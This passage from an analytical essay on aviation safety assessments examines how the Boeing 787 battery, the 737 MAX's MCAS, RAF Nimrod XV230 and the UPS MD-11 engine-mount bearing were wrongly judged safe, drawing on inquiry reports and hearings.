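Boeing's treatment of short circuits depended on the assumption that the failure would stay in one cell, but the NTSB found that the safety assessment never stated this assumption or gave engineering reasons for it. Boeing had said it was following a draft FAA circular on safety assessments. Under that draft, applicants were to identify and justify their assumptions, and to build extra caution into the analysis or the design where they could not fully justify an important one.

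Several reviewers missed the gap. Some were FAA engineers, and others were Boeing employees whom the FAA had authorised to act on its behalf.

One reason was that no document traced the FAA's special condition on thermal runaway to Boeing's assumption, then to a battery requirement and a test. The battery specification had no requirement for how the battery should behave with one cell in thermal runaway, so the engineers who planned the qualification tests had none to check. A reviewer who compared the tests with the specification would have found nothing missing. The NTSB also found no discussion of the assumption in the available minutes of monthly meetings between Boeing and the FAA.

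The NTSB believed that reviewers who saw the assumption in writing would probably have demanded more tests or a battery that could safely contain the failure of all eight cells. That is plausible but uncertain, because FAA staff had already heard about the nail test and had not insisted on another. To object, a reviewer would have had to know both that the conclusion depended on this test and that the test lacked the ground wire.

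In March 2014 a joint team from the FAA and Boeing gave a more favourable assessment, reporting that the 787 "was soundly designed" and that both organisations had effective processes for finding and correcting problems. Eight months later the NTSB attributed the Boston fire to Boeing's failure to design for the worst effects of a short circuit and the FAA's failure to notice this deficiency.

The battery's design controls failed most clearly on the second of the four questions, whether a control would suffice as specified. Boeing and its suppliers knew about short circuits and thermal runaway, but their analysis left out how these could lead to a battery fire. They relied on the gaps and insulation between cells without testing them against any defined requirement. The third question, whether the battery was built as specified, remains partly open. When NTSB investigators visited the factory,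 they saw that welding produced loose debris and that flattening the cells' internal layers left wrinkles. Both defects could lead to a short circuit, and inspection could not reliably detect either.

Boeing redesigned the battery with more insulation between the cells and put it in a sealed steel enclosure, with a duct to carry smoke out of the aircraft. Nobody knew what had started the short circuits, so the enclosure was useful because its protection did not depend on the cause. On 14 January 2014 a cell vented in a 787 parked at Narita airport near Tokyo. According to the Japan Transport Safety Board, the other seven cells still gave normal voltage and the enclosure kept the battery's fluid out of the cabin. This was only one event, but it tested in service the claim that had failed a year earlier. It was also the third cell failure in less than 250,000 flight hours, so cells were still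 failing far more often than Boeing had estimated.

### What MCAS did

On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after take-off. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa. The two accidents killed 346 people. In both, false data from one sensor caused a flight-control function to activate automatically and push the nose down repeatedly.

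The function was the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software in the flight-control computer. The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and it might not have met the FAA's handling rules in some nose-high manoeuvres. Those rules are meant partly to ensure that a pilot feels increasing resistance when pulling the nose up towards a stall. MCAS corrected the handling by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down.

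MCAS acted when the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air, was too high. The aircraft has a sensor for this angle on each side of the nose, but MCAS used only one at a time. If that sensor gave a false high reading, MCAS pushed the nose down even when the aircraft was flying normally.

The fullest technical account of how this design was approved is the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). The FAA set up the review team under Christopher Hart, a former NTSB chairman, with members from NASA, nine foreign aviation authorities and the FAA itself. The FAA members had not worked on the MAX's certification. The team spent two weeks examining certification documents and data held by Boeing.

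Boeing first designed MCAS for steep turns at high speed. Flight tests then showed that the aircraft also behaved unacceptably near a stall at low speed, so Boeing extended MCAS to cover that case. The stabiliser has to move further at low speed to have the same effect, so Boeing raised the limit on its movement per activation from about 0.6 degrees to 2.5 degrees.

The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing had based its safety assessment of MCAS on Revision C of the software requirements, which covered only high speeds. Revision D added the low-speed values, and the FAA certified the aircraft with Revision E. The team saw no documented risk, failure or safety analysis of MCAS after Revision C. Boeing had decided that high speed was the critical case and that the assessment therefore didn't need revising.

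### Four seconds to respond

Boeing rated an unwanted activation of MCAS as "major" in the normal range of flight and "hazardous" in a wider range that aircraft seldom enter. Both ratings are below "catastrophic", the only rating for which the FAA prohibits a single failure from causing the condition, so Boeing could let MCAS depend on one sensor.

To meet the hazardous limit of one in 10 million flight hours, Boeing multiplied the probability of a system failure by one in a thousand, its figure for how likely the aircraft was to be in that wider range. A system that failed once in 10,000 hours could then meet the limit:

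1/10,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/10,000,000.

The Joint Authorities Technical Review said this was not standard practice. In its view, the one-in-a-thousand figure came from guidance meant to help engineers choose flight tests, not to support a calculated failure rate.

The ratings also relied on pilots to correct the fault quickly. Boeing assumed that a pilot would need one second to recognise the problem and three more to react. MCAS moved the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees a second, so a full activation of 2.5 degrees took about nine seconds. In four seconds the stabiliser would move about 1.1 degrees, which Boeing thought a pilot could easily overcome.

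Boeing had taken the four-second figure from FAA instructions to test pilots, who know which failure is coming and how to respond. Airline pilots on ordinary flights have no such warning. The review team found no study that supported the figures, and it traced the three-second reaction time to 1968 guidance on autopilots. A NASA study of working airline pilots had measured substantially longer times, even for events the pilots expected.

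Boeing also had its own evidence against the assumption. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) describes a 2012 simulator session in which a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation and found the result "catastrophic". In the version the FAA later certified, MCAS could complete its full 2.5-degree movement in ten seconds.

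Besides setting off MCAS, a false reading from the sensor could make the control column shake to warn of a stall and bring up messages that the speed and altitude readings disagreed. In recommendations to the FAA in September 2019, the NTSB pointed out that Boeing's simulator tests had moved the stabiliser without reproducing the sensor failure, so the test pilots never faced these other alarms. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found the same weakness in the written analysis. Boeing's assumptions about how pilots would handle a faulty sensor came from earlier 737s, which did not have MCAS.

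A separate Boeing analysis covered combinations of failures across the aircraft. For the angle-of-attack sensors, it included only what Boeing considered the worst case, in which one sensor stopped working and the other gave false readings. Boeing had already rated that case as catastrophic, so its engineers did not update the analysis when they added MCAS. They never examined the apparently milder case in which one sensor gave false readings and the other worked normally. Analysing the worst case alone is safe only if the protections against it also cover the milder cases.

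### Repeated activations

Boeing concluded that several unwanted activations of MCAS were no worse than one, because the crew would return the aircraft to balance after each. That would be true if the crew did so, since every new activation would start from the same safe position.

According to the FAA's summary of its later review (FAA, 2020), each MCAS activation moved the stabiliser by a fixed amount from its current position. Pilots would ordinarily correct the movement with the electric trim switch, but releasing the switch reset MCAS. If the sensor still showed a high angle five seconds later, MCAS moved the stabiliser again.

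A series of MCAS activations could become much more dangerous than one. If MCAS moves the stabiliser 2.5 degrees each time and the pilots reverse only 1.5 degrees, a figure invented for illustration, the aircraft is one degree further out of balance after each cycle and three degrees out after three. Eventually the pilots can no longer hold the nose up by pulling on the control column, because the column moves only the elevator, a smaller surface hinged to the stabiliser.

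After the Lion Air crash, the FAA warned airlines about the problem and ordered them to give pilots a revised procedure for a runaway stabiliser. Pilot action still failed as a safeguard a second time when the Ethiopian aircraft crashed four months later.

### How the documents hid the whole function

The FAA knew that MCAS existed, but the Joint Authorities Technical Review found that separate groups within the agency had received information about it in fragments, which made its importance hard to see. Many of Boeing's documents were revisions of those for the previous 737, and the description of MCAS was scattered among them. The review team judged that FAA engineers could not have learned from these documents which signals MCAS used or how far it could move the stabiliser.

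Boeing also did not update the certification plans when it extended MCAS to low speeds. The FAA received only a summary of the hazard assessment, too late to influence the design. The assumptions behind the assessment were in Boeing's internal papers. Boeing removed MCAS from the draft manual for flight crews, so the FAA board that decided what training pilots needed was not fully aware of the system.

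The rules for updating an existing aircraft required Boeing to assess only the parts it had changed and any areas affected by those changes. The angle-of-attack sensors were the same as on the previous 737, and adding MCAS did not affect them, so they fell outside both groups. But the sensors affected MCAS, so a false reading that had once caused only misleading warnings could now move the stabiliser. Members of the review team recommended that the FAA also require assessment of areas "affecting a change".

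No single assessment covered MCAS from the sensor to the pilot. The team accepted spreading an analysis over several documents if someone examined the complete function and recorded the results clearly. It also had the impression that Boeing wrote its hazard assessments to document a finished design rather than to guide one. Once the design was finished, adding a second sensor or limiting the movement would have meant reopening earlier decisions, and Boeing concluded that procedures and training were enough.

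The team believed that, with full information, the FAA would probably have demanded a formal paper on this new use of the stabiliser, and that the paper would probably have revealed that the stabiliser could overpower the elevator. Nobody can confirm this, and the team reached its view after two crashes had shown what to look for. Still, the case is stronger than the equivalent one for the 787, because the FAA had heard about the nail test that Boeing relied on for the battery, whereas the documents it received on MCAS omitted key facts. The FAA had also delegated approval of some MCAS safety documents to Boeing staff, an arrangement that Congress later reformed.

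### Whether Boeing followed the rules

Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the certification of the MAX had complied with the regulations. The Joint Authorities Technical Review supports them on one important point, finding that they followed the rules, policy and guidance of the time when they decided that the MAX could be certified as an update of an older aircraft and determined which safety standards would apply.

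The team was less satisfied with the work done under those standards. It asked the FAA to recheck whether the MAX complied with rules on automatic flight guidance, the flight manual and stall tests. Boeing had chosen to follow an industry standard for developing aircraft systems, but the team found many instances where its process did not meet the standard's objectives. Boeing had also relied on pilots first with MCAS, although its own instructions were to consider removing a hazard, or protecting against it through design or warnings, before doing so.

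The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure argued that even compliance would be a weak defence, because the regulatory system was "fundamentally flawed" if an aircraft that met the rules could crash twice in less than five months. The committee blamed faulty technical assumptions and a lack of openness at Boeing, and grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA. Staff of the Democratic majority wrote the report, and its language is far harsher than the technical team's. But it drew on an estimated 600,000 pages of records and two dozen official interviews, and the two inquiries agree on the assumptions about pilots.

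Hart, the technical team's chairman, similarly wrote in his covering letter that "compliance with every applicable regulation and standard does not necessarily ensure safety". He reasoned that complex systems can interact in ways that no rule-writer foresaw.

As with the 787, the assessment failed most clearly on whether the control would suffice as specified, because the main control was the pilots' response. The hazard analysis was also incomplete. Boeing had considered repeated activations and dismissed them, and it had never examined a false reading from one sensor together with all the alarms it would trigger. The software issued repeated commands because Boeing had designed it to. There was also a failure in service, since a repair shop had miscalibrated the replacement sensor on the Lion Air aircraft and nobody detected the error. Such errors are foreseeable, though, and they become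 far more dangerous when a powerful function relies on a single sensor.

Both cases broadly fit Bloomfield and Rushby's view that aircraft developers go wrong when setting requirements rather than when building to them, although the doubts about the battery factory fit it less well. Neither case can show how often approved assessments are wrong, since investigators studied them only because the aircraft had failed.

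### The return to service and the 2024 rule

The FAA reviewed the MAX for more than 18 months before it let the aircraft fly again in November 2020. More than 40 staff worked on the review full time, and this time the agency itself made every decision about whether the MCAS changes complied with the rules. Its 2020 summary describes the main design changes.

| Original design | Revised design |
|---|---|
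| MCAS relied on one angle-of-attack sensor | The software uses both sensors and guards against a false reading from either |
| MCAS could act again after each correction by the pilot | MCAS can act only once each time the sensors show a high angle |
| Repeated movements could add up to more than the elevator could counter | MCAS stops while the pilots still have enough elevator movement to control the aircraft |
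| A rare fault in a flight-control computer required prompt action by the pilots | The computers monitor each other and shut down false stabiliser commands |

The last change dealt with a problem that neither crash had revealed. Boeing and the FAA found it when they examined the safety assessment for MCAS as a whole, the kind of analysis the technical team had found missing from the original certification. This is good evidence that such an analysis can find hazards that separate assessments miss, although the reviewers also had far more time and a strong reason to look.

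The FAA also required changes outside MCAS. Boeing revised eight emergency procedures and proposed new training. It restored the warning for disagreement between the two sensors, which had worked only on aircraft with an optional display. Airlines had to test both sensors on every aircraft before it returned to service, and an independent final check was added to the sensor's repair manual.

A wider reform of safety assessments had been pending since 2002, when an advisory committee proposed new wording for section 25.1309 and its accompanying guidance. Boeing had used a draft of that guidance for the 787. In 2019 the Joint Authorities Technical Review urged the FAA to speed up the reform, complaining that the delay let manufacturers use "geriatric guidance".

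The FAA finally adopted the rule, *System Safety Assessments*, in August 2024. It applies more consistent criteria across an aircraft's systems, including flight controls and engines. The regulation itself now includes the limits for major, hazardous and catastrophic failure conditions and the ban on single failures that lead to catastrophe.

Much of what is new concerns latent failures, which stay hidden until something else goes wrong. Where a latent failure could contribute to a hazardous or catastrophic condition, the manufacturer must eliminate it if practical, or else shorten the time it can stay hidden. The rule is stricter still when two failures together would be catastrophic and one could stay hidden for more than one flight. The manufacturer must then show three things:

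- Adding another layer of protection would be impractical.
- Once the hidden failure has occurred, the remaining failure is still remote, at about one in 100,000 flight hours or less.
- The hidden failures that could combine with the visible one have a total probability of no more than one in a thousand.

The backup device described earlier, with its one-in-a-thousand chance of having failed silently, would just meet the last of these limits.

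These requirements alone would not have stopped the original MCAS. Boeing rated an unwanted activation as major or hazardous, and the ban on single failures still applies only to catastrophic conditions. The ban would have covered MCAS only if a reviewer had rejected the four-second assumption and insisted on a catastrophic rating.

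## Written safety judgements on aircraft already in service: Nimrod and the MD-11

The 787 battery and MCAS failed before either had much of an operating record. Engineers who assess an older aircraft have decades of flying to draw on, which seem to supply evidence that no test programme can. People relied on such evidence for the Royal Air Force's Nimrod and the MD-11 freighter. In both fleets, mechanics and crews had already seen signs of the problem that later destroyed an aircraft, but the written judgements omitted those signs or explained them away.

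### Fuel beside a hot pipe

On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230, an RAF reconnaissance aircraft, had just refuelled from a tanker over Afghanistan when its crew received warnings of fire and smoke. Six minutes after the first warning, it exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Enemy forces nearby cut short the work at the crash site, and most of the wreckage later disappeared, but investigators had photographs and some of the recording equipment.

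The government asked Charles Haddon-Cave, a senior barrister, to examine how the Ministry of Defence (MOD) and its contractors had satisfied themselves that the Nimrod was safe. He published *The Nimrod Review* (2009) after a two-year inquiry. He wrote in its summary, republished as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, that he had no doubt a pipe called the cross-feed duct had ignited the fuel. According to the Society of Petroleum Engineers (SPE), the duct carried hot air from one engine to another so that crews could shut engines down and restart them in flight. It ran close to fuel pipes through a compartment beside a fuel tank and could reach 400 degrees.

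The danger built up over twenty years. Hawker Siddeley fitted the duct in about 1969. British Aerospace added an extra air-conditioning unit fed by the duct in about 1979, then a permanent in-flight refuelling system in about 1989.

Investigators disagreed about where the fuel came from. The RAF's Board of Inquiry thought an overflow during refuelling and a leak from a pipe coupling equally likely. Haddon-Cave had new evidence and favoured the overflow. Fuel could leave through a relief valve ahead of the compartment, run back along the outside of the fuselage and seep in again through joints and seals. Haddon-Cave rejected the coroner's conclusion about the fuel as contrary to the evidence.

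The Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases*, guidance from the regulator that the MOD created after the review, points out that if Haddon-Cave was right, probably nothing on the aircraft malfunctioned. The valve released excess fuel and the duct carried hot air, as their designers intended. Checking each part against its drawing could not have revealed the danger, which came from putting the parts close together.

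### Four years of work and an afternoon's sign-off

Work on the Nimrod's safety case began in April 2001, and regulations made such cases compulsory for military aircraft in September 2002. The work took until March 2005 and cost more than £400,000, according to a passage from the review quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. BAE Systems, the successor to the aircraft's manufacturers, carried out the first two phases, and the MOD's Nimrod project team carried out the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser.

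BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified". Hazard H73, the risk of a catastrophic fire from the cross-feed duct, was in both groups. For many of the open hazards, BAE Systems recommended further work only in vague terms. Haddon-Cave found that at the handover meetings in 2004, the company gave the impression that it had finished the work and deliberately did not disclose how much remained.

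Two sets of reviewers could have discovered this by reading the reports. The MOD team did not read them carefully, and QinetiQ's representatives approved the work without reading any of them. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, a speech to nuclear engineers, Haddon-Cave (2017) recalled that the sign-off took place during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon.

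The MOD team then had to settle the outstanding hazards itself, and it rated H73 "tolerable". According to Army Technology, the team's leader told the inquest that they had graded an explosion in the compartment as "improbable", and that a higher grade would have led to further action. The fatal hazard was on the list, but the team misjudged its likelihood. The list omitted the route by which overflowing fuel could reach the duct, although fuel had escaped from the valve and re-entered the fuselage on earlier flights.

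The Military Aviation Authority's manual describes several claims that made a fire seem less likely or easier to control than it was.

| Claim in the safety case | The aircraft in service |
|---|---|
| A system to detect and suppress fire protected the area | The area had neither detection nor suppression |
| The cross-feed duct was in use only while engines were starting | Crews used it routinely in flight to supply air conditioning |
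| Insulation kept the surface of the hot ducts cooler than the air inside | The insulation had gaps, some sections had none, and some of it was in poor condition |
| A fuel coupling would leak about once in a million flying hours | By 2006 operational aircraft had about one coupling leak a fortnight |

One leak a fortnight is 26 a year. At the estimated rate of one leak per million flying hours, 26 leaks would take 26 million hours, or nearly 3,000 years of continuous flight by one aircraft. The gap is smaller if the estimate was for each coupling, because an aircraft has many, but the Military Aviation Authority still considers the estimate far too optimistic.

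A pilot could have quickly corrected the claim about the duct, and a mechanic could have corrected those about insulation and fire suppression by inspecting the aircraft. Nobody at RAF Kinloss, where the Nimrods were based, worked on the safety case, and few people there knew it existed. The complete version was accessible from only one computer terminal, at a BAE Systems site. The false claim about fire suppression probably did the most harm, because anyone who believed it had less reason to examine the fire hazard closely.

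### "Safe anyway"

Haddon-Cave traced much of this to a widespread belief that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. The people involved thought they were documenting what they already knew, and the work became a paperwork exercise. That belief would explain why so many open hazards alarmed nobody, since people who held it would see an open hazard as unfinished paperwork rather than a possible reason to stop flying.

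Thirty years without this kind of accident was weaker evidence of safety than it seemed, because failure-free hours only loosely limit how high the rate of a rare event could be, and because the aircraft had changed during those years. The permanent refuelling system was about 17 years old when XV230 was lost, so earlier flying provided little evidence about its overflows. From the late 1990s the RAF also flew the Nimrods harder, over Kosovo, Iraq and Afghanistan, and the airframes were ageing while the MOD kept postponing their retirement.

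Nimrod's service record also contained warnings. Fuel leaks had been common since the 1970s, and people had grown used to them because none had led to disaster. In November 2004, about four months before the safety case was finished, the air-conditioning branch of the hot duct ruptured on another Nimrod, XV227. Haddon-Cave thought this should have been a "wake up call". Together, maintenance records and incident reports documented both ingredients of the fire, leaking fuel and the hot duct. In *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety*, addressed to the oil industry, Haddon-Cave (2013) called it a "big mistake" to infer safety from 30 years of flying.

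### Blame, and objections to the review

Haddon-Cave called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" and singled out ten people for significant criticism. Eight were from the three organisations that worked on the safety case, and two were senior officers who had run defence logistics. He also blamed years of reorganisation and cuts after the Strategic Defence Review of 1998, including a target to reduce costs by 20% in five years.

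He believed that a competent safety case would have found the fire risks and prevented the accident. His view is convincing for the duct, because H73 was already on the list and the reassuring claims about it were easy to check. The refuelling overflow was harder to foresee, since an analyst had to connect a valve outside the compartment with a pipe inside it. But dealing with the hot duct would have reduced the danger from either source of fuel, so the analysts did not need to find both.

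In its *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230* (2009), BAE Systems accepted full responsibility for failing to follow its own procedures and apologised unreservedly.

The main objections come from a campaign website that focuses on when the decline began and who was responsible. *The validity of the Nimrod Review (2009)* argues that Haddon-Cave ignored evidence tracing the failures to a 1987 RAF supply policy, and that a proper safety case should already have existed when the Nimrod team commissioned one. *Formal notifications of systemic airworthiness failings* contrasts the 20% savings he condemned with three successive 28% cuts to the airworthiness budget from 1991. A third page, *Airworthiness delegation*, accuses him of protecting those responsible and blaming innocent officers.

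These are one side's claims, but if they are correct, the people Haddon-Cave criticised inherited a worse position than he acknowledged. They still don't show that the safety case was adequate. Even according to the website, the safety case may have been poorly managed, and the compartment had no fire suppression system, regardless of when the decline began.

### From safety case to "Risk Case"

Haddon-Cave found many of the same weaknesses across military safety cases. Consultants wrote long documents about aircraft they had never seen, describing them as designed and ignoring their age. Auditors then checked whether the consultants had followed the process. A former railway inspector had similarly complained to Lord Cullen's Ladbroke Grove inquiry that auditors followed paper trails and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate.

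Haddon-Cave still called safety cases "invaluable" when properly used. He recommended that the MOD keep them under the name "Risk Cases", to show that their purpose was to manage risk and not to assume safety. Each type of aircraft would have one concise Risk Case for its whole life, backed by a single register of risks. The regulator and the armed services would write it themselves instead of hiring industry, and front-line crews and mechanics would have a major role.

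He also endorsed a proposal by John McDermid and Tim Kelly, safety researchers at the University of York. Under it, a safety case for an old system would argue that "the risks are controlled" rather than that "the system is safe", and would indicate where more work was needed. This would have mattered for H73, because a writer who must report the state of the risks has to list an open hazard. If the task is instead to show that the aircraft is safe, the writer has a motive to close the hazard or play it down.

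In *Nimrod Review*, a December 2009 statement on the government's response, Haddon-Cave (2009) welcomed the MOD's acceptance of 80 of his 84 recommendations, including a new approach to safety cases. The new name for them did not last, and the Military Aviation Authority's current manual requires an "Air System Safety Case". The manual calls for operators' involvement and a clear argument, as he wanted. But the authority acknowledges that safety cases have all too often simply stored evidence without coherently connecting it to the claim.

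### The ring inside the engine mount

Civil aviation divides the safety argument among several organisations. The manufacturer is responsible for the design, the maintenance company for its repairs and the airline for its operations. The Military Aviation Authority considers this workable because airlines fly in stable, well-understood conditions. The arrangement also requires each organisation to tell the others what they need to know.

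On 4 November 2025, UPS Flight 2976, an MD-11 freighter, was taking off from Louisville, Kentucky, when its left engine tore away from the wing. The aircraft rose about 30 feet and crashed into an industrial area. Three pilots and 12 people on the ground died.

The engine hung from a pylon, the strut that joins it to the wing. Two lugs, metal fittings with holes through them, sit one behind the other at the rear of the pylon. A single spherical bearing, a steel ball inside a steel ring called the race, sits in both holes. A bolt through the bearing attaches the lugs to the wing, and the bearing helps spread the load evenly between them. According to the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report*, the race had split around its circumference and both lugs had fatigue cracks, which grow as a part is loaded repeatedly.

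The NTSB held a public hearing in May 2026. Aviation Week's *UPS Accident Probe Finds Trail Of Missed Clues* (2026) gives the fullest account of the evidence and indicates that the cracking began in a grease groove on the inside of the race. Boeing, which acquired the MD-11's designer, McDonnell Douglas, in 1997, had known for years that the race could crack there. It calculated that if one lug failed, the second would hold, so it did not expect a cracked race to bring down an aircraft.

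A second lug protects well against a flaw in the first, but much less well against a broken race, because the same race sits in both lugs and its failure can damage both. A calculation for one broken lug and one sound one does not cover this common-cause failure.

The original paperwork also did not link the bearing to the consequences of its failure. Rohr, which supplied the pylon, had classified the lugs as "principal structural elements", parts whose failure could destroy the aircraft, but had not classified the bearing as one. Boeing's assessment of MCAS had a similar gap for the angle-of-attack sensors.

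### "Not a safety issue"

An airline reported the first known failure to Boeing in 2002. The bearing race had broken in half and the forward lug was bent, leaving a gap of 0.032 inches between the tops of the two lugs. Boeing recommended replacing the bearing at once and the whole rear mount at the next major overhaul. Investigators found no evidence that Boeing had put the event through its in-service safety process, which would have brought it before an internal board and to the FAA's attention.

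In September 2007, a maintenance company found another broken race, this time with a cracked lug, on an aircraft that had flown only 6,058 cycles (a cycle is one take-off and landing). The crack was too large for mechanics to smooth out, so Boeing recommended replacing the mount. This event did go to the safety board, which concluded that it was "not a safety issue" because the bearing's failure "will not cause the lug joint failure".

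Boeing gave three reasons: its analysis of cracks in the lug showed practically no growth, the joint would survive the loss of one lug, and mechanics would see any problem in time. Airlines had to inspect the mount every 30 months, alternating general visual and detailed inspections, so each type was due every 60 months.

The first two reasons were calculations, and the evidence already available was hard to reconcile with them. The 2002 event showed that a broken race could bend a lug, and the 2007 event involved a crack early in the aircraft's life. Neither event proved that both lugs would fail, but the board needed an explanation of how the crack had appeared before it could rely on an analysis of how slowly cracks grew.

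The third reason did not hold for the aircraft that crashed. UPS's programme required both visual inspections every 72 months, and mechanics had last done both in October 2021, four years before the crash. They had also greased the bearing 17 days before it. Such work could easily miss a broken race, because the bearing is deep inside the mount. Funk (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *UPS never required detailed inspection of part that failed before engine flew*, that problems are hard to spot without removing the engine.

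After the accident, UPS inspected its 26 MD-11s and found broken races on three. Boeing had told airlines in 2008 that existing inspections were "sufficient" to detect a complete failure of the race. All three went undetected until UPS looked for them specifically, which is strong evidence against Boeing's claim.

McDonnell Douglas may have correctly judged the danger of a failed bearing race in 1980. Jeff Guzzetti, a former FAA and NTSB investigator, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that a company bulletin that year called such a failure a "safety of flight condition", and that he was surprised Boeing did not use the same description in 2011. In 1979 a DC-10, the aircraft from which the MD-11 was developed, had lost its left engine and pylon on take-off from Chicago, and 273 people died. Investigators attributed that accident to damage during maintenance.

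### What the letters left out

Boeing redesigned the bearing without the groove and told airlines about the change in May 2008 in a service letter, a format usually reserved for routine information. A service bulletin would have signalled a more serious problem. The letter described only the 2007 event and did not mention the cracked lug. UPS evaluated it and decided no action was needed.

Boeing received three more reports within nine months. In one, the lugs had deformed, with a gap of 0.027 inches between them, although an electromagnetic test found no cracks. When Boeing revised the letter in February 2011, it again omitted the damage to lugs. According to the NTSB's account of the letter, quoted by FlightGlobal, Boeing had determined that failure of the bearing "would not result in a safety of flight condition".

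The revised letter recommended the new bearing only when an airline found the old one unserviceable, and even then did not forbid fitting another of the old design, according to an NTSB investigation update. UPS again took no action.

A reader of either letter would have learned that a part sometimes broke and that its maker considered this harmless. An airline could not challenge that judgement without knowing about the bent and cracked lugs.

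### Ten incidents and no complete record

Investigators counted ten earlier failures of this bearing. Airlines and maintenance companies had reported five only to Boeing, two only to the FAA, and two to both. They had reported the tenth, on a FedEx aircraft in December 2022, to neither, and nobody had a complete list before the accident.

Boeing opened one safety case file with the FAA, covering just two of the incidents, because it treated a later UPS event as an extension of the one from 2007. The rules allowed this at the time. Under the current process, each similar event would get its own file, and several files could prompt the FAA to start its own review. The FAA receives about 4,000 such reports a year from Boeing and issues 50 to 100 mandatory orders as a result, so how Boeing classifies an event strongly affects how much attention it gets.

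Boeing no longer has complete records of the seven incidents it knew about. The analysis of the 2002 failure is missing, and the company's witnesses could not explain why it had reported some events and not others. "I don't understand the decision protocol that they used," said Scott Hirsch, a senior Boeing director, who added that all of the events would be reportable today. The conclusion that the problem was harmless stood for years, but neither Boeing nor an outsider can now check the earliest decision because the reasoning behind it is lost.

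### The inspection that moved

Apart from the visual checks, airlines had to examine the lugs with equipment that can find cracks too small to see. The original threshold for the first such examination was 19,900 cycles. In 2014 Boeing applied to extend the thresholds for 104 structural parts of the MD-11, and used a fatigue-life calculation to justify 29,260 cycles for the lugs. The FAA approved the request, although one lug had cracked by 6,058 cycles, less than a third of the original threshold.

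The FAA's review relied heavily on Boeing's analysis, which was meant to take account of experience in service, including the safety reports. Those reports were incomplete because Boeing had judged in 2007 that most of the bearing failures were not worth reporting. The omissions made the operating record look better in 2014 and so made a later inspection easier to justify.

The accident aircraft had flown 21,043 cycles. The special examination of its lugs would have come due 1,143 cycles before the crash under the old threshold, but was still some 8,000 cycles away under the new one. An examination at 19,900 cycles would have been the most sensitive check on the parts that failed, though nobody can yet say whether it would have found a crack, since that depends on when the race broke and how fast the damage grew afterwards.

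### Boeing, UPS and the FAA

Boeing and FAA officials acknowledged at the hearing that they had misunderstood the risk. UPS also pointed to two statements in a single Boeing letter, according to Insurance Journal's *UPS Never Required Detailed Inspection of Part That Failed in Louisville Crash* (2026). Boeing wrote that the existing inspection requirements were sufficient, which is hard to reconcile with its statement that changes to the bearing inspection were "warranted" so that mechanics would reliably detect a race moving out of place.

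UPS argues that it relied on Boeing. According to Claims Journal's *NTSB Says UPS Didn’t Act After 2011 Boeing Letter on Defect* (2026), the NTSB's lead investigator confirmed that UPS engineers had reviewed both letters and concluded that no action was necessary. But UPS says Boeing told it the failure would not endanger a flight. It also says Boeing put the improved inspection in the maintenance manual without adding it to the federally approved schedule, which would have made it compulsory. A UPS director testified that knowing about the damaged lugs would have made the airline more concerned. That is believable, though UPS had a broken bearing on one of its own aircraft and could have asked more questions about it.

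Melanie Violette, an FAA safety adviser, testified that the cracked lug in 2007 never entered the reporting process, and that the decision "might very well have been different" if it had. Boeing's rationale did mention a lug crack analysis, but engineers also analyse hypothetical cracks to see how a structure would tolerate them, so a reader might not have realised that someone had found a real one.

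Guzzetti assigned some responsibility to all three organisations and to the company that maintained the aircraft. The NTSB had not published its final report by early December 2026, though its chair said in May 2026 that the board hoped to do so by May 2027 (NTSB, 2026). The board could still change the account of how the mount failed or add causes that the hearing did not cover. The omissions from the service letters, the gaps in reporting and the change of threshold are documented whatever the board concludes.

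The FAA let the MD-11 fly again in May 2026, with the redesigned bearing and more frequent inspections. UPS had already retired its fleet.

### A lock with no reported defect

A suspected control can also still appear sound after an official examination. On 12 June 2025 an Air India Boeing 787 crashed shortly after take-off from Ahmedabad, killing 260 people. India's Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau said in its preliminary report that the two engine fuel switches had changed from "run" to "cutoff" about a second apart.

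Each switch has a mechanical lock, so a pilot must lift the switch before moving it to the other position. In 2018, the FAA issued a bulletin about Boeing 737 switches that had been installed with the lock disengaged. It recommended inspections of similar switches on other models, including the 787, but did not consider the problem an unsafe condition or make the inspections compulsory. Air India told the Indian investigators that it had not carried them out. By July 2026, official tests of the 787's lock had reported no defect.

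Such a test shows whether a particular switch stays in place under the forces applied. Tests on switches from other aircraft provide only indirect evidence about the two in the cockpit at Ahmedabad. Finding that the lock works also does not establish what caused the change to "cutoff", because the lock is designed to prevent accidental movement while still letting a pilot cut off the fuel when an engine catches fire. Investigators need the flight recorders, the wreckage and an examination of the electrical system connected to the switches to find out what happened on the flight.

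## Controls that were missing, misrepresented or ignored: Toyota, Grenfell and the Titan submersible

Inquiries into Toyota's cars, the Grenfell Tower fire and the *Titan* submersible each heard strong evidence that a protection was not what its makers had described. A mechanic could have seen by looking that fire suppression did not protect the Nimrod's hot duct, but it is much harder to see whether a chip corrects errors in its own memory, how a wall will burn, or whether layers of carbon fibre are separating.

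### Toyota's missing error correction

In 2007 Jean Bookout, aged 76, left an Oklahoma freeway in a 2005 Toyota Camry, sped down the exit ramp and crashed. The crash seriously injured her and killed her passenger, according to *Embedded Expert* (2013), an account of the trial that followed. Other Toyota owners later complained that their cars had accelerated on their own. In these cars, sensors report the accelerator pedal's position to a computer, which moves the throttle without a cable linking the pedal to the engine. The throttle is a valve that controls the engine's power by controlling how much air it takes in.

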